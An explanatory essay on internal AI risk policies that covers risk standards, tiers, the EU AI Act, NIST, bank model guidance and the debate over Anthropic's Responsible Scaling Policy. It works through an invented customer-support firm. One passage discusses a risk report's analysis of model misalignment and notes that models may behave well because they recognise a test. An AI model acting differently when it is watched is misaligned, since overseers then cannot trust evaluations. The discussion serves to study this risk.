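# Internal AI risk management policies: risk standards, human oversight and the monitoring of unanticipated risks

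## What an internal AI risk policy is and what laws and standards ask of it

An internal AI risk policy is a company's set of binding written rules for identifying, judging, reducing and tracking the risks of its AI systems. The company's leaders use it to set how much risk they accept, who decides whether to release a system, how people supervise a running system, and what employees do when they find a problem nobody foresaw. The policies of the developers of the most capable general-purpose models attract most of the public attention, but the same questions arise at any firm that builds a product on someone else's model, and they are easier to follow there.

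The support firm, an invented example, has eighty employees and sells one product, an assistant that answers customers' questions in a chat window. The assistant runs on a language model that the firm licenses from a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models). Forty businesses use the assistant, mostly online shops but also an energy supplier and a bank. Their customers have 200,000 conversations with it a month. It can look up an order, explain a bill, and issue a refund of up to €50 without human approval.

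Before the next release, the firm has to decide whether the assistant is good enough to ship. In testing, it gave a wrong answer about overdue bills in 1 conversation out of 100, and households could lose their electricity over some of those bills. The sales director wants to release on Monday and the lead engineer wants two more weeks, so the firm also has to settle who makes the final decision. It has to find out whether the human agents at the shops, who can take over a conversation, see enough of it to know when they should. Six months after release, one of those agents notices that customers have started asking the assistant whether a food supplement is safe with their medication. The firm never meant the assistant for that, but it answers fluently. Does the agent have anyone to tell, and can that person switch the feature off?

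A firm without a policy still answers all of these questions. It answers them on the day, under pressure, and probably differently each time.

### Hazard, harm and risk

The basic vocabulary comes from product safety. Harm is injury or damage to someone's health, property, money or rights. A hazard is a potential source of harm. The assistant's tendency to misstate the deadline for paying an overdue electricity bill, for example, is a hazard. Harm occurs when a family trusts the answer, misses the deadline and loses its heating.

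Article 3 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses similar measures. Under its *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central chapter of its AI risk framework, an organisation documents the likelihood and magnitude of each impact it has identified, including beneficial ones. It bases these estimates on expected use, past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders.

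Some made-up numbers show what the estimate involves. Suppose the energy supplier's customers hold 20,000 of the monthly conversations, and 2% of these concern disconnection. The assistant gets the date wrong in 1% of those, and a quarter of the customers who receive a wrong date act on it and lose their supply. The expected number of households cut off each month is

20,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.25 = 1.

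Of these factors, only the 1% error rate describes the assistant's accuracy. The others depend on what people ask it and how far they trust it, which the firm can't learn from a test set. The last factor is the one the firm is most likely to be guessing.

Suppose next that the assistant issues 10,000 refunds a month and gets 5% of them wrong, by €12 on average. These errors cost the shops €6,000 a month. If the firm prices a disconnection at €1,000 and multiplies probability by severity, the refund errors count as six times as large a risk as the disconnection. Few people would put the refunds first, because shops can absorb and correct a €12 error, while a family's week without heating can't be undone. The EU defines risk as a "combination" of probability and severity but doesn't specify how to combine them, so a policy needs a rule for doing so. A risk standard, which is a criterion of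 acceptable risk that the firm sets in advance, provides that rule.

The firm might send every question about disconnection to a human agent. If this catches nine cases in ten, the expected number falls from one household a month to a little over one a year. The risk that remains after controls is called the residual risk, and somebody at the firm has to accept or refuse it.

Two more terms, provider and deployer, describe who is responsible for what. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work. The frontier developer is the provider of the model, the support firm is the provider of the assistant, and the shops, the bank and the energy supplier are deployers. The support firm is also a deployer when its programmers use an AI tool to write code. Providers and deployers know different things.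 For example, the support firm has the test results, while the energy supplier knows which customers are behind on their bills. NIST warns that people in charge of one part of an AI system's life often can't see or control the other parts, which makes the system's effects hard to predict. A provider's policy therefore has to cover what the provider tells its deployers and what it expects them to report back.

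### Policy, procedure and public framework

A policy sets requirements, and a procedure sets out how staff meet them. American bank regulators make roughly this distinction in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three agencies issued jointly in April 2026. Under the guidance, policies "define risk management expectations" and provide a way to assess the size of a risk, while procedures establish the process for monitoring and control and allocate resources to it.

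The support firm's policy might include the rule that a person can take over any conversation about disconnection within two minutes. The procedure then covers which queue the conversation enters, who is on the rota, what the agent clicks, and how the firm tests the handover each month. A team leader can rewrite the procedure when the firm changes its ticketing software, but the two-minute rule should change only when the people who accepted the risk change their minds. A policy full of screenshots is out of date within months, and staff learn to ignore it. If the policy promises only "appropriate human oversight", nobody can check whether the firm is following it.

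A third kind of document is a public safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in which a company tells outsiders how it manages risk. Internal rules usually go further, naming the people responsible and recording weaknesses that the company has good reason not to publish. The two can come to differ, which now carries more legal risk. Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer that fails to follow its own published framework faces a civil penalty, so its staff have to do what the framework says. The support firm's nearest equivalent is the safety page it sends to prospective customers. If the firm promises there that customers can reach a human within two minutes, the promise may well end up in a contract, and the firm will need a staff rota that can meet it.

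### From bank models to AI systems

Much of what now appears in AI policies began in banking. Banks use statistical models to score borrowers and price loans, and they can lose a lot of money if a model is wrong or misused. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on this "model risk", known by its Federal Reserve reference number, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). Under this approach, a bank keeps an inventory of its models, has them validated, and regularly compares their outputs with actual outcomes. It also arranges "effective challenge", critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get changes made.

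On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with SR 26-2, which keeps those ideas. The agencies say that it contains no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it, though they may still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of models. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They exclude generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself, because they consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". The bank that uses the support firm's assistant therefore gets no direct guidance on it from SR 26-2, only the general advice to use its existing risk practices to choose controls for tools the text doesn't cover.

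It is odd that the agencies left out the systems banks were busy adopting. In April, the agencies said they would soon ask for public input on banks' use of AI. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of 4 November, then introduced a framework to help OCC examiners evaluate how banks use the technology. "Super intelligence" has been the federal government's term for artificial intelligence, including ordinary chatbots, since an executive order published in the Federal Register on 2 October 2026.

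The OCC's framework (2026) lists customer service among the uses it covers, so examiners could well ask the bank about the support assistant. They would use the framework to aid their own judgement. Morrison Foerster's client alert, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), points out that it creates no supervisory expectations for banks. The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category, since AI adds to operational, compliance and credit risks that a bank already manages. This is a fair argument for a bank to add AI to its existing policies instead of writing a new one. It helps the support firm much less, because a company of eighty people has no risk department whose rules it could extend.

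The banking approach also covers a narrow range of harms, because SR 26-2 treats model risk as adverse financial consequences. A family without heating counts only if the bank or supplier ends up paying for it. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is broader and covers impacts on individuals, groups, communities, organisations and society.

NIST divides the work into four functions. *Govern* covers responsibilities, training and the organisation's tolerance for risk. *Map* means working out what the system is for, who will use it and whom it could affect. *Measure* covers testing before release and monitoring afterwards, and *manage* covers deciding which risks to treat first and treating them. The support firm would be mapping when it learned that one of its customers was an energy supplier, and measuring when it found the 1% error rate. NIST says the framework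 is voluntary and that its list of actions is neither a checklist nor a fixed sequence.

Item 3.1 under *measure* is directly relevant to the agent who noticed the questions about medication. Under this item, an organisation has approaches, personnel and documentation for tracking what NIST calls "existing, unanticipated, and emergent AI risks", for instance by comparing how a system was meant to perform with how it performs in use. Unanticipated risks are those that nobody had identified before release, and emergent risks arise from interaction or a change in use rather than from a single faulty part. Personnel matter because a firm can automate tests for faults it already knows about, but it needs someone to notice when customers start asking a shopping assistant about medication, and that person needs somewhere to record it.

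NIST is replacing the 2023 framework. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. The accompanying diagram has the same four functions, so a firm that has organised its policy around them will probably not have to start again.

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission added a third source in December 2023 with ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems. A management-system standard specifies the processes an organisation must run, not how safe its products must be, and an outside auditor can certify that the organisation runs them. In a table matching its framework to the standard's final draft, NIST lists clauses on an AI policy, risk assessment, risk treatment, impact assessment, internal audit and management review. For item 3.1, on unanticipated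 risks, the nearest matches NIST found were the general clauses on the management system, risk assessment and impact assessment. These clauses match the item only loosely, so a customer who wants to know whether the support firm looks for problems it did not foresee should probably ask, even if the firm is certified.

No general law requires the support firm to hold that certificate, but its bank customer might refuse to sign a contract without one. For small providers, this kind of pressure can matter more than the law.

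### What is binding, and on whom, in December 2026

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or the credit scoring of individuals, or because it is a product regulated under Annex I or a safety component of one. Providers of high-risk systems will have to run risk and quality management systems and design for human oversight. European standards bodies have been preparing a separate standard for quality management, EN 18286.

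None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Lawmakers said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. If a provider has lawfully put a type of system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk duties apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It is doubtful how much the exemption for older systems protects software that its maker rebuilds every few months.

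The support assistant is not high-risk as sold. A help function inside a regulated product usually wouldn't be either, since the European Union now excludes systems meant solely for user assistance from those that fulfil a safety function, based on the provider's statement of intended purpose. But if the bank adapts the assistant to judge which customers should get a loan, it is using it for credit scoring, which Annex III lists as a high-risk use. Under Article 25 of the Act, the bank then becomes the system's provider and takes on a provider's duties. The support firm must cooperate with the bank and give it technical information, unless the firm had clearly specified beforehand that the assistant may not be turned into a high-risk system. The Omnibus adds fines for failing to cooperate and share this information.

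What binds the support firm today is modest:

- It must tell people that they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious.
- It must mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way, with some exceptions. Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply.
- It must take measures to support the AI literacy of its staff. The original Act obliged companies to ensure a sufficient level as far as they could. In the amended Article 4 the European Union asks only for supportive measures and adds that no company has to guarantee any particular level in any individual.

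The Act's outright prohibitions also apply to the firm, but a support assistant is unlikely to come close to breaching them. No part of the Act now in force requires the firm to have a risk policy.

Its supplier is in a different position. Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, and those whose models pose "systemic risk" must assess and reduce it. The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply, and developers who sign its safety chapter commit to writing and following a risk framework. Signing is voluntary, and the European Union describes such codes as having "limited legal effect". A provider may rely on an approved code but does not get a presumption of conformity, which treats a company that meets an official standard as complying with the law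 until someone shows otherwise.

Two American states have also legislated for frontier developers. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main obligations fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines by a threshold of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state by set deadlines. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, places similar duties on large developers from 1 January 2027 and sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. The loss of one household's heating after a wrong answer about a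 bill is far below the threshold for catastrophic risk, so only rules that the support firm and the energy supplier write for themselves could prevent it.

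## Risk standards: how much risk a provider will accept

To write such a rule, the support firm has to set a limit on a harm it would rather not cause at all. It can't promise zero errors, because an assistant that explains overdue bills will sometimes explain one wrongly, and the only sure way to prevent that is to stop it from answering. The firm therefore needs a risk standard before anyone sees the test results. Once the sales director has promised a customer a Monday release, staff will be inclined to accept a 1% error rate, and perhaps 2%, to meet the date.

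Managers discuss such limits in terms that sound alike and that many companies use interchangeably. They are more useful when kept apart.

| Term | Meaning | At the support firm |
|---|---|---|
| Risk appetite | The kinds and amount of risk that leaders are willing to take in pursuit of their aims | Small refund errors are a fair price for automation; anyone's heating, health or credit is not |
| Risk tolerance | The most they will put up with of one kind of risk | One severe harm per million conversations |
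| Acceptability criterion | The test that a system has to pass, including how strong the evidence must be | With 95% confidence, the rate of severe harm is below one per million |
| Residual risk | What remains of one risk after controls | 0.5 disconnections per million |
| Overall residual risk | What remains of all the risks, taken together | Disconnections, dangerous advice and leaked account details combined |

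The firm's leaders set its risk appetite, its risk tolerance and the criterion, but the firm can only estimate the assistant's residual risk. NIST's 2023 framework describes risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives, and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to bear.

Each residual risk can be within the limit while the overall residual risk exceeds it. The handover to human agents cut disconnections from one a month, or 5 per million conversations, to 0.5 per million, which is within the limit. Suppose the assistant has four other hazards that each cause 0.4 severe harms per million. Each of the five risks is within the limit, but together they come to 2.1 per million, about twice the limit. The overall risk may be even higher because several of the controls depend on the same human agents, so a breakdown in their queue would raise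 several risks at once.

### The process in the draft European standard

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a process for setting these limits and judging a system against them. It is a draft standard, prEN 18228, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC submitted to their national members in May 2026 for enquiry, the stage at which members comment. They warn on the cover that the text may change without notice and should not be called a European Standard.

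Its main purpose is to help providers comply with Article 9 of the AI Act, on risk management for high-risk systems. The central duty is in Article 9(5). According to Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, a provider must use design or safeguards to reduce residual risk to an acceptable level, and should not deploy the system if even state-of-the-art measures can't achieve this. The duty doesn't bind the support firm, but CEN-CENELEC intend the process for providers of any size, and the firm can adopt it.

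The process starts with a policy for how to set criteria. CEN-CENELEC list this policy among management's responsibilities and treat it as separate from the criteria themselves. The support firm's directors might use it to specify who proposes a limit, what evidence that person needs and when the firm reconsiders the limit. This would prevent the engineers who run the tests from also choosing the pass mark.

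The provider next sets its criteria for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk. It bases them on the system's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse, including unintentional misuse. The AI Act's definition of intended purpose includes uses described in the provider's sales material. If a provider advertises an assistant that can answer anything a customer asks, it will struggle to argue that questions about medication fall outside the intended purpose.

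After setting the criteria, the provider identifies hazards and the situations where they could hurt someone, and estimates the probability and severity of each harm. It compares the estimates with the criteria, tests the system, and adds controls where a risk is too high. VDE's *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), a guide from the German electrical engineering association, gives the order in which a provider should choose controls: safe design, then protective measures, and only as a last resort information and training for users. For the support firm, safe design could mean that the assistant copies the payment deadline from the energy supplier's database instead of composing it. A handover to a human agent is a protective measure, and a line under the chat window telling customers to check important dates is user information. Without a fixed order, a firm would be tempted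 to start with the line under the chat window because it is the cheapest of the three.

The provider then estimates the residual risks and judges whether they are acceptable, both individually and together. According to VDE, the provider may not place the system on the market if the overall residual risk is unacceptable. If it is acceptable, the provider documents the remaining risks and discloses them in the instructions for use. The provider keeps collecting information after release.

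CEN-CENELEC require objective criteria but specify no acceptable level of risk. No single figure would suit both a shopping assistant and a system that sorts emergency calls. However, a careless firm could set a limit of one hundred severe harms per million, measure its performance perfectly, and still have an objective criterion. The main restraint is that providers must take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, so a firm would find it hard to defend a limit far looser than accepted good practice in its trade. CEN-CENELEC also exclude risks to the organisation itself, such as lost sales, which the banking guidance would count.

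### One severe harm per million conversations

Suppose the support firm has grown fiftyfold and handles 10 million conversations a month. Its directors accept at most one severe harm per million conversations, or ten a month. Without controls, the assistant causes 20 per million, or 200 a month. The firm adds the database lookup and the handover to human agents, and the rate falls to 2 per million, or 20 a month.

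The controls have prevented nine-tenths of the harm, but the assistant still fails because the criterion applies to the harm that remains. Bad luck is unlikely to explain the failure. If 20 severe harms occur in a month, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 1.2 to 3.1 per million, which is entirely above the limit. The firm can add another control or narrow the assistant's purpose to exclude disconnection. The directors also have the authority to raise the limit to two per million, but doing so in the week the results arrive, with no new reason to think the harm less serious, would show that the firm never really had a standard.

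A limit expressed as a rate allows more total harm as volume grows. At the firm's old volume, a limit of one per million allowed one severe harm every five months, and at its current volume the same limit allows ten a month. No individual customer faces a greater risk than before, but the firm may hurt fifty times as many people, so its directors might reasonably want a cap on the total as well.

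Now suppose that further controls work and the engineers believe the rate is below one per million. How much evidence would show it? If each conversation has a probability p of causing severe harm, and conversations are independent of one another, the chance of n in a row without a severe harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The firm wants n to be large enough that, if p were really one in a million, a clean run of that length would happen only 5% of the time:

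(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ −ln(0.05) / p ≈ 3 / p.

By the statistical rule of three, if an event doesn't occur in n trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. To show at that level that severe harm occurs in at most one in a million conversations, the firm needs about 3 million conversations without severe harm. If one severe harm occurs, the firm needs about 4.7 million conversations in total.

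Three million conversations take nine days at the new volume. They would have taken fifteen months at the old one, and the firm would have rebuilt the assistant several times in that period, arguably restarting the count each time. If the conversations are live, the firm is also exposing customers to the risk it wants to rule out. Even a good system can fail the test, because a system whose true rate was half the limit would have only a 22% chance of producing three million clean conversations.

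The assumption that conversations are independent is the one most likely to fail. If the energy supplier changes its deadlines and the assistant keeps quoting the old ones, hundreds of people get the same wrong answer in the same week. Similarly, three million simulated conversations generated from 200 templates may provide little more evidence than 200 trials. The calculation also assumes that the firm learns of every harm. If it learns of only one in three, it needs 9 million conversations with no reported harm.

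It can manage with far fewer tests if it breaks the risk into parts. Say that 1 conversation in 500 touches on something that could lead to severe harm, and that a quarter of the people who get a wrong answer act on it. The assistant then meets the limit if it is wrong in at most 1 in 500 of those sensitive conversations, because

1/500 × 1/500 × 1/4 = 1/1,000,000.

Under the rule of three, the firm needs only 1,500 test conversations without a mistake to show that error rate. This smaller number depends on assumptions. The figure of a quarter is a guess, and the list of sensitive topics includes only those somebody thought of, so it omits medication.

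### Numbers, words and safety cases

A numerical limit suits a firm that can count its harms, because outsiders can check it and a breach is hard to dispute. But people who have to meet the limit may change how harms are counted instead of reducing them. If the support firm counts only the harms that customers report, it can improve its rate by making the complaint form harder to find. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewriting of Anthropic's safety policy, warns more generally in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that when staff think a safety requirement is unreasonable, they may work hard to meet its letter and neglect its spirit.

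For the rarest and worst harms, a provider may have no incidents from which to estimate the risk. A frontier developer can't run 3 million trials to find out whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic (2026), announcing the new policy in February, reported that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. The company could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that it was high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because stronger models appear before such a long study is finished.

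A company can describe the outcome it refuses to accept instead of stating a probability. For one class of models, for example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that a developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm by using or stealing the model. Reviewers can apply this standard to a threat for which they have no data, but they will disagree about what "significantly" means. A model that raises someone's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 doubles that chance but adds very little to it in absolute terms. Two honest reviewers could therefore reach different verdicts, and a reviewer under pressure to release the model can pick the convenient one.

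A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic now prefers this approach for future models because it found fixed lists of controls "overly rigid". Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains an example of such an argument. The report's analysis of misalignment, in which a model pursues ends its developers did not intend, has eight main claims, and Anthropic states its confidence in words. One claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support it, based partly on experience with earlier models and the company's own alignment tests. In each of these four, Anthropic rates the possibility as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

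Critics can see how an argument like this fits together and test each step. The overall conclusion is stronger than any of the four claims supporting it. That inference is sound if the claims are independent lines of evidence, but weak if a single blind spot affects several of them. One such blind spot would be models behaving well because they recognise a test, which Anthropic lists among the limitations of its analysis.

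The drawback is that someone has to judge the argument. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ widely over what counts as good risk assessment, and thinks third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

The support firm probably needs a mix of standards. Refund and billing errors are frequent enough to measure against a numerical limit. A flat prohibition is better for a few things, such as recommending a dose of medicine. For rare, severe harms, a two-page argument with rough estimates is more honest than a precise-looking rate or the word "low", because readers can find the assumption the answer depends on.

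### Harms to rights

Under CEN-CENELEC's draft, a provider assesses risks to fundamental rights by probability and severity, as it does risks to health and safety, although this method is poorly suited to rights.

An average can conceal an unfair distribution of errors. Suppose two versions of the assistant each handle 10,000 valid refund requests. Version A wrongly refuses 4% of them, whoever is asking. Version B wrongly refuses 3% of the 9,000 requests in the national language and 13% of the 1,000 in other languages. Both wrongly refuse 400 people, at the same cost in euros, so the risk calculated as probability times severity is the same. Yet version B treats a minority much worse, and this may be unlawful discrimination where language correlates with ethnic origin.

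Other interferences with rights are certain to happen. If the energy supplier used the assistant to infer from every conversation whether a customer was ill, it would intrude on privacy each time, by design. Estimating the probability of this intrusion would be no use, so the supplier would have to ask whether it had a good enough justification.

Teichmann observes that the AI Act has no numerical thresholds for acceptable bias or loss of privacy, and that striking the balance takes political and ethical judgement as well as technical analysis. Standards bodies and regulators have to work out the measures over time. CEN-CENELEC have made a start with an informative annex on criteria for interferences with rights, which offers guidance but imposes no requirements. Their definition of a "serious incident", taken from the Act, also gives a hint about what is acceptable, since harm to health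 or property has to be serious to count, while any breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights counts.

This suggests a criterion in two parts. First, the firm does not accept any rate of treating some people worse without a lawful justification. Second, to find such cases, it might investigate whenever the rates of wrongful refusal for two groups differ by more than two percentage points. This second part works only for large groups. With 1,000 requests, the firm can measure a 13% refusal rate to within about two points either way. With 50 requests, the margin is about nine points, and the firm could miss a gap as bad as version B's.

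### Anthropic's case against an unconditional limit

All the limits so far concern harm from a provider's own system, and Anthropic used to set its limit for catastrophic risk in the same way. Under its earlier policy, it committed to reducing the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did, and to pausing if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place. It dropped that commitment in version 3, from February 2026. It now lists some safeguards that it will maintain regardless of competitors, and recommends the more demanding ones for the whole industry. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, from July, as current.

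The argument, which the company makes partly in the policy and partly in its announcement, has four premises:

1. The danger to society depends on what all frontier developers do, not just one.
2. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and advance the public good.
3. A careful developer can't count on competitors to match its safeguards, or on governments to make them.
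4. The strongest safeguards may be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

Anthropic concludes that a company should promise unconditionally only what it can deliver alone.

Although risks from several developers add up, each developer's share can still matter. Suppose that five companies each impose an independent 1% chance of catastrophe a year. The combined annual chance is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. If one company stops, it falls to about 3.9%. Stopping alone would leave most of the danger in place, but if all five companies continue for that reason, none of it goes away. In the April critique *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz also sees merit in a plain moral rule, crediting Drake Thomas with the point that there is a reasonably strong case for simply not imposing material existential risk on the planet.

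Anthropic can still justify going ahead with a model by arguing that it adds little to the risk from other developers' models, but it commits to openly acknowledging any significant absolute risk. If that comparison plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must explicitly approve the risk report.

The policy's case depends mostly on the claim that stopping alone makes matters worse, and the policy acknowledges that the situation it warns of "has not yet arisen". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, argue that a pause would have been a credible signal of serious risk and could have spurred others to act. Karnofsky doubts this because he expects a long period in which a developer can show neither that its models are safe nor that they are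 dangerous, and he thinks most people would see a pause during that period as crying wolf. He grants that a unilateral pause might someday be the best way to raise the alarm, but he objects to promising one in advance.

It is also unclear how much influence a developer loses by falling behind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies copy one another's responsible practices to attract staff and customers. In a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes that this still works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues from this that if a company can set an example from second place, it has less reason to race for first.

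Amodei revealed in the same essay that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the chief reasons were to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and no security incident had prompted the delay. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. So a leading developer can slow down alone for weeks without having promised to. This is much weaker evidence about the case Karnofsky had in mind, because he thought that protecting models against state-backed attackers might require a pause of years.

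Anthropic wrote in February that American policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that talk of safety had yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level. Critics reply that political will depends partly on what the leading companies say. One commenter on LessWrong, discussing *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wanted Amodei to tell the public that a pause was possible and desirable. Williams and Freund argue that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should by its own logic press harder for regulation. The company has moved in that direction. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and in November he proposed legislation that would include a limit on how fast AI systems may improve their successors. But he still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI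 first.

The premise about safeguards is the best documented. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which judged its highest level of model security "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community. One might expect Anthropic to follow the rule in ordinary product safety, where a provider that can't make its system acceptable keeps it off the market. Its defenders can answer that the rule works there because a regulator applies it to every competitor. Anthropic also had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold because, as Williams and Freund explain, crossing one triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. That seems the strongest argument for the change, since a strict limit does little good if it distorts the estimates that people compare with it.

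Even if all four premises hold, they support a conditional promise, and the older policy already contained a condition. Under version 2, Anthropic might have lowered its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Mowshowitz points out that this exception applied only if a competitor moved first, whereas Anthropic is now willing to cross a threshold first. Many people had understood the old commitment as binding and regard the change as a broken promise. Karnofsky replied that people should expect a completely new kind of framework to change dramatically.

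The new conditions are narrow. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors have contained catastrophic risk and it has not yet matched them. Neither condition covers a close race against at least one careless rival, the situation the argument is about. The company says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause in that case. Karnofsky himself finds it implausible that the rest of the industry would slow down too. If he is right, the second condition will rarely be met.

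The support firm could make the same argument on a smaller scale. If it withdrew its assistant, the energy supplier might buy a worse one, and more families would lose their heating. That would occasionally be true, but a provider that follows prEN 18228 compares itself with the state of the art, and so with competitors who do better, not with the worse competitors that Anthropic's argument relies on. The premise about governments also fails for the support firm, because its rivals are subject to the same courts and consumer law.

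## Risk tiers: matching controls to the system

The support firm needs evidence on the scale of 3 million clean cases for its assistant, but it would be unreasonable to require that much before its staff could use an AI tool that summarises meetings. A company of eighty people can't test every system as thoroughly as its most dangerous product, and if it tries, it will probably test them all badly. The usual solution is to assign each system to a risk tier, which determines the controls it gets.

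### What a tier determines

A system's risk tier should determine who approves its release, how much testing is done before release, what human oversight the system needs, how often staff check its performance, and who may grant an exception.

Tiers tend to fail through exceptions, because a sales director who can waive the testing will sooner or later do it. In SR 26-2, the American guidance on bank models, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies accept that a bank may urgently need a model before it has finished validating it. They suggest that the bank then tell those involved about the model's limitations, and restrict its use or monitor it more closely. The support firm could also give every exception an end date.

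Internal tiers are separate from the legal classes in the EU's AI Act. Lawmakers based those classes on fields of use, such as recruitment, whereas a firm bases its tiers on its own products and customers. A system can therefore be low on one scale and high on the other. The support assistant isn't high-risk in law, yet one wrong answer can leave a household without heating. If the firm buys software to filter applications for the two jobs it advertises each year, that software is high-risk in law however few people apply, but a firm that sorts its systems by the number of people affected might put it in the lowest tier.

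The firm's own tier can add to the controls required by a system's legal class, but should never remove any. Numbering the tiers also helps, because a customer's lawyers may take a top tier called "high-risk" to mean the legal class.

### Three ways of assigning a tier

Bank regulators start from how a bank uses a model. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies define a model's materiality by its exposure and its purpose, either of which can make the model material. Exposure is how much the output matters to the bank's decisions, which a bank can often measure, for example by the size of the loan portfolio involved. Assessing purpose requires judgement. For instance, a model that helps the bank meet regulatory requirements generally counts as riskier than one that doesn't. The agencies distinguish materiality from inherent risk, which comes from the model's complexity, assumptions and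 data. A simple model that prices every mortgage may therefore need closer supervision than a complex one that predicts queues in a branch.

The agencies also warn that models that share data or assumptions can fail together. This matters a great deal to the support firm, because its assistant and meeting summariser run on the same licensed language model.

Materiality in this sense means importance to the bank. Only 400 of the support firm's 200,000 monthly conversations concern disconnection, so if the firm sorted by share of business, it would give little weight to the most dangerous thing its assistant does.

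A firm can avoid this by looking at how much an output influences a decision and what happens if that decision is wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration (2025) takes this approach in its draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*. One example is a drug with a life-threatening side effect. A company wants a model to predict which trial participants are at low risk and don't need to stay in hospital for observation after a dose. The model alone would determine who stays, so its influence is high, and a mistake could kill someone. If a separate medical test also had to clear each participant, the model would have less influence and the company could rely on weaker evidence that the model is reliable.

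Providers can easily understate how much a system influences decisions. They can write that a tool merely "supports" a decision even when staff receive 200 recommendations a day and accept nearly all of them. The tier should depend on what people do with the output, which a provider can only estimate before release.

Frontier developers, by contrast, supply one model to customers with thousands of purposes. They therefore sort models into tiers by capability, such as whether a model can help someone with ordinary scientific training make a biological weapon. A developer can test for this before it has any customers. But these tiers don't distinguish the support firm's summariser from its assistant, because both use the same model.

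Suppose next that a city asks the firm to build a screener that checks applications for housing benefit and recommends which to reject. The firm sorts its three systems by influence and consequence, and arrives at these controls:

| | Meeting summariser | Support assistant | Benefits-eligibility screener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | Low: people who attended can correct it | High: it issues refunds alone, and customers act on its answers | High: caseworkers see its recommendation first |
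| Consequence of an error | A forgotten task | Usually a few euros, occasionally a household's heating | A family loses its rent money |
| Class under the AI Act | Not high-risk | Not high-risk | High-risk |
| Internal tier | 1 | 2, but 3 for disconnection | 3 |
| Approval | Team leader | Head of product; a director for disconnection | All the directors |
| Testing before release | Thirty meetings | Refund and billing tests, plus 1,500 sensitive conversations without a mistake | Several thousand past cases, with error rates by group, then a trial run that affects nobody |
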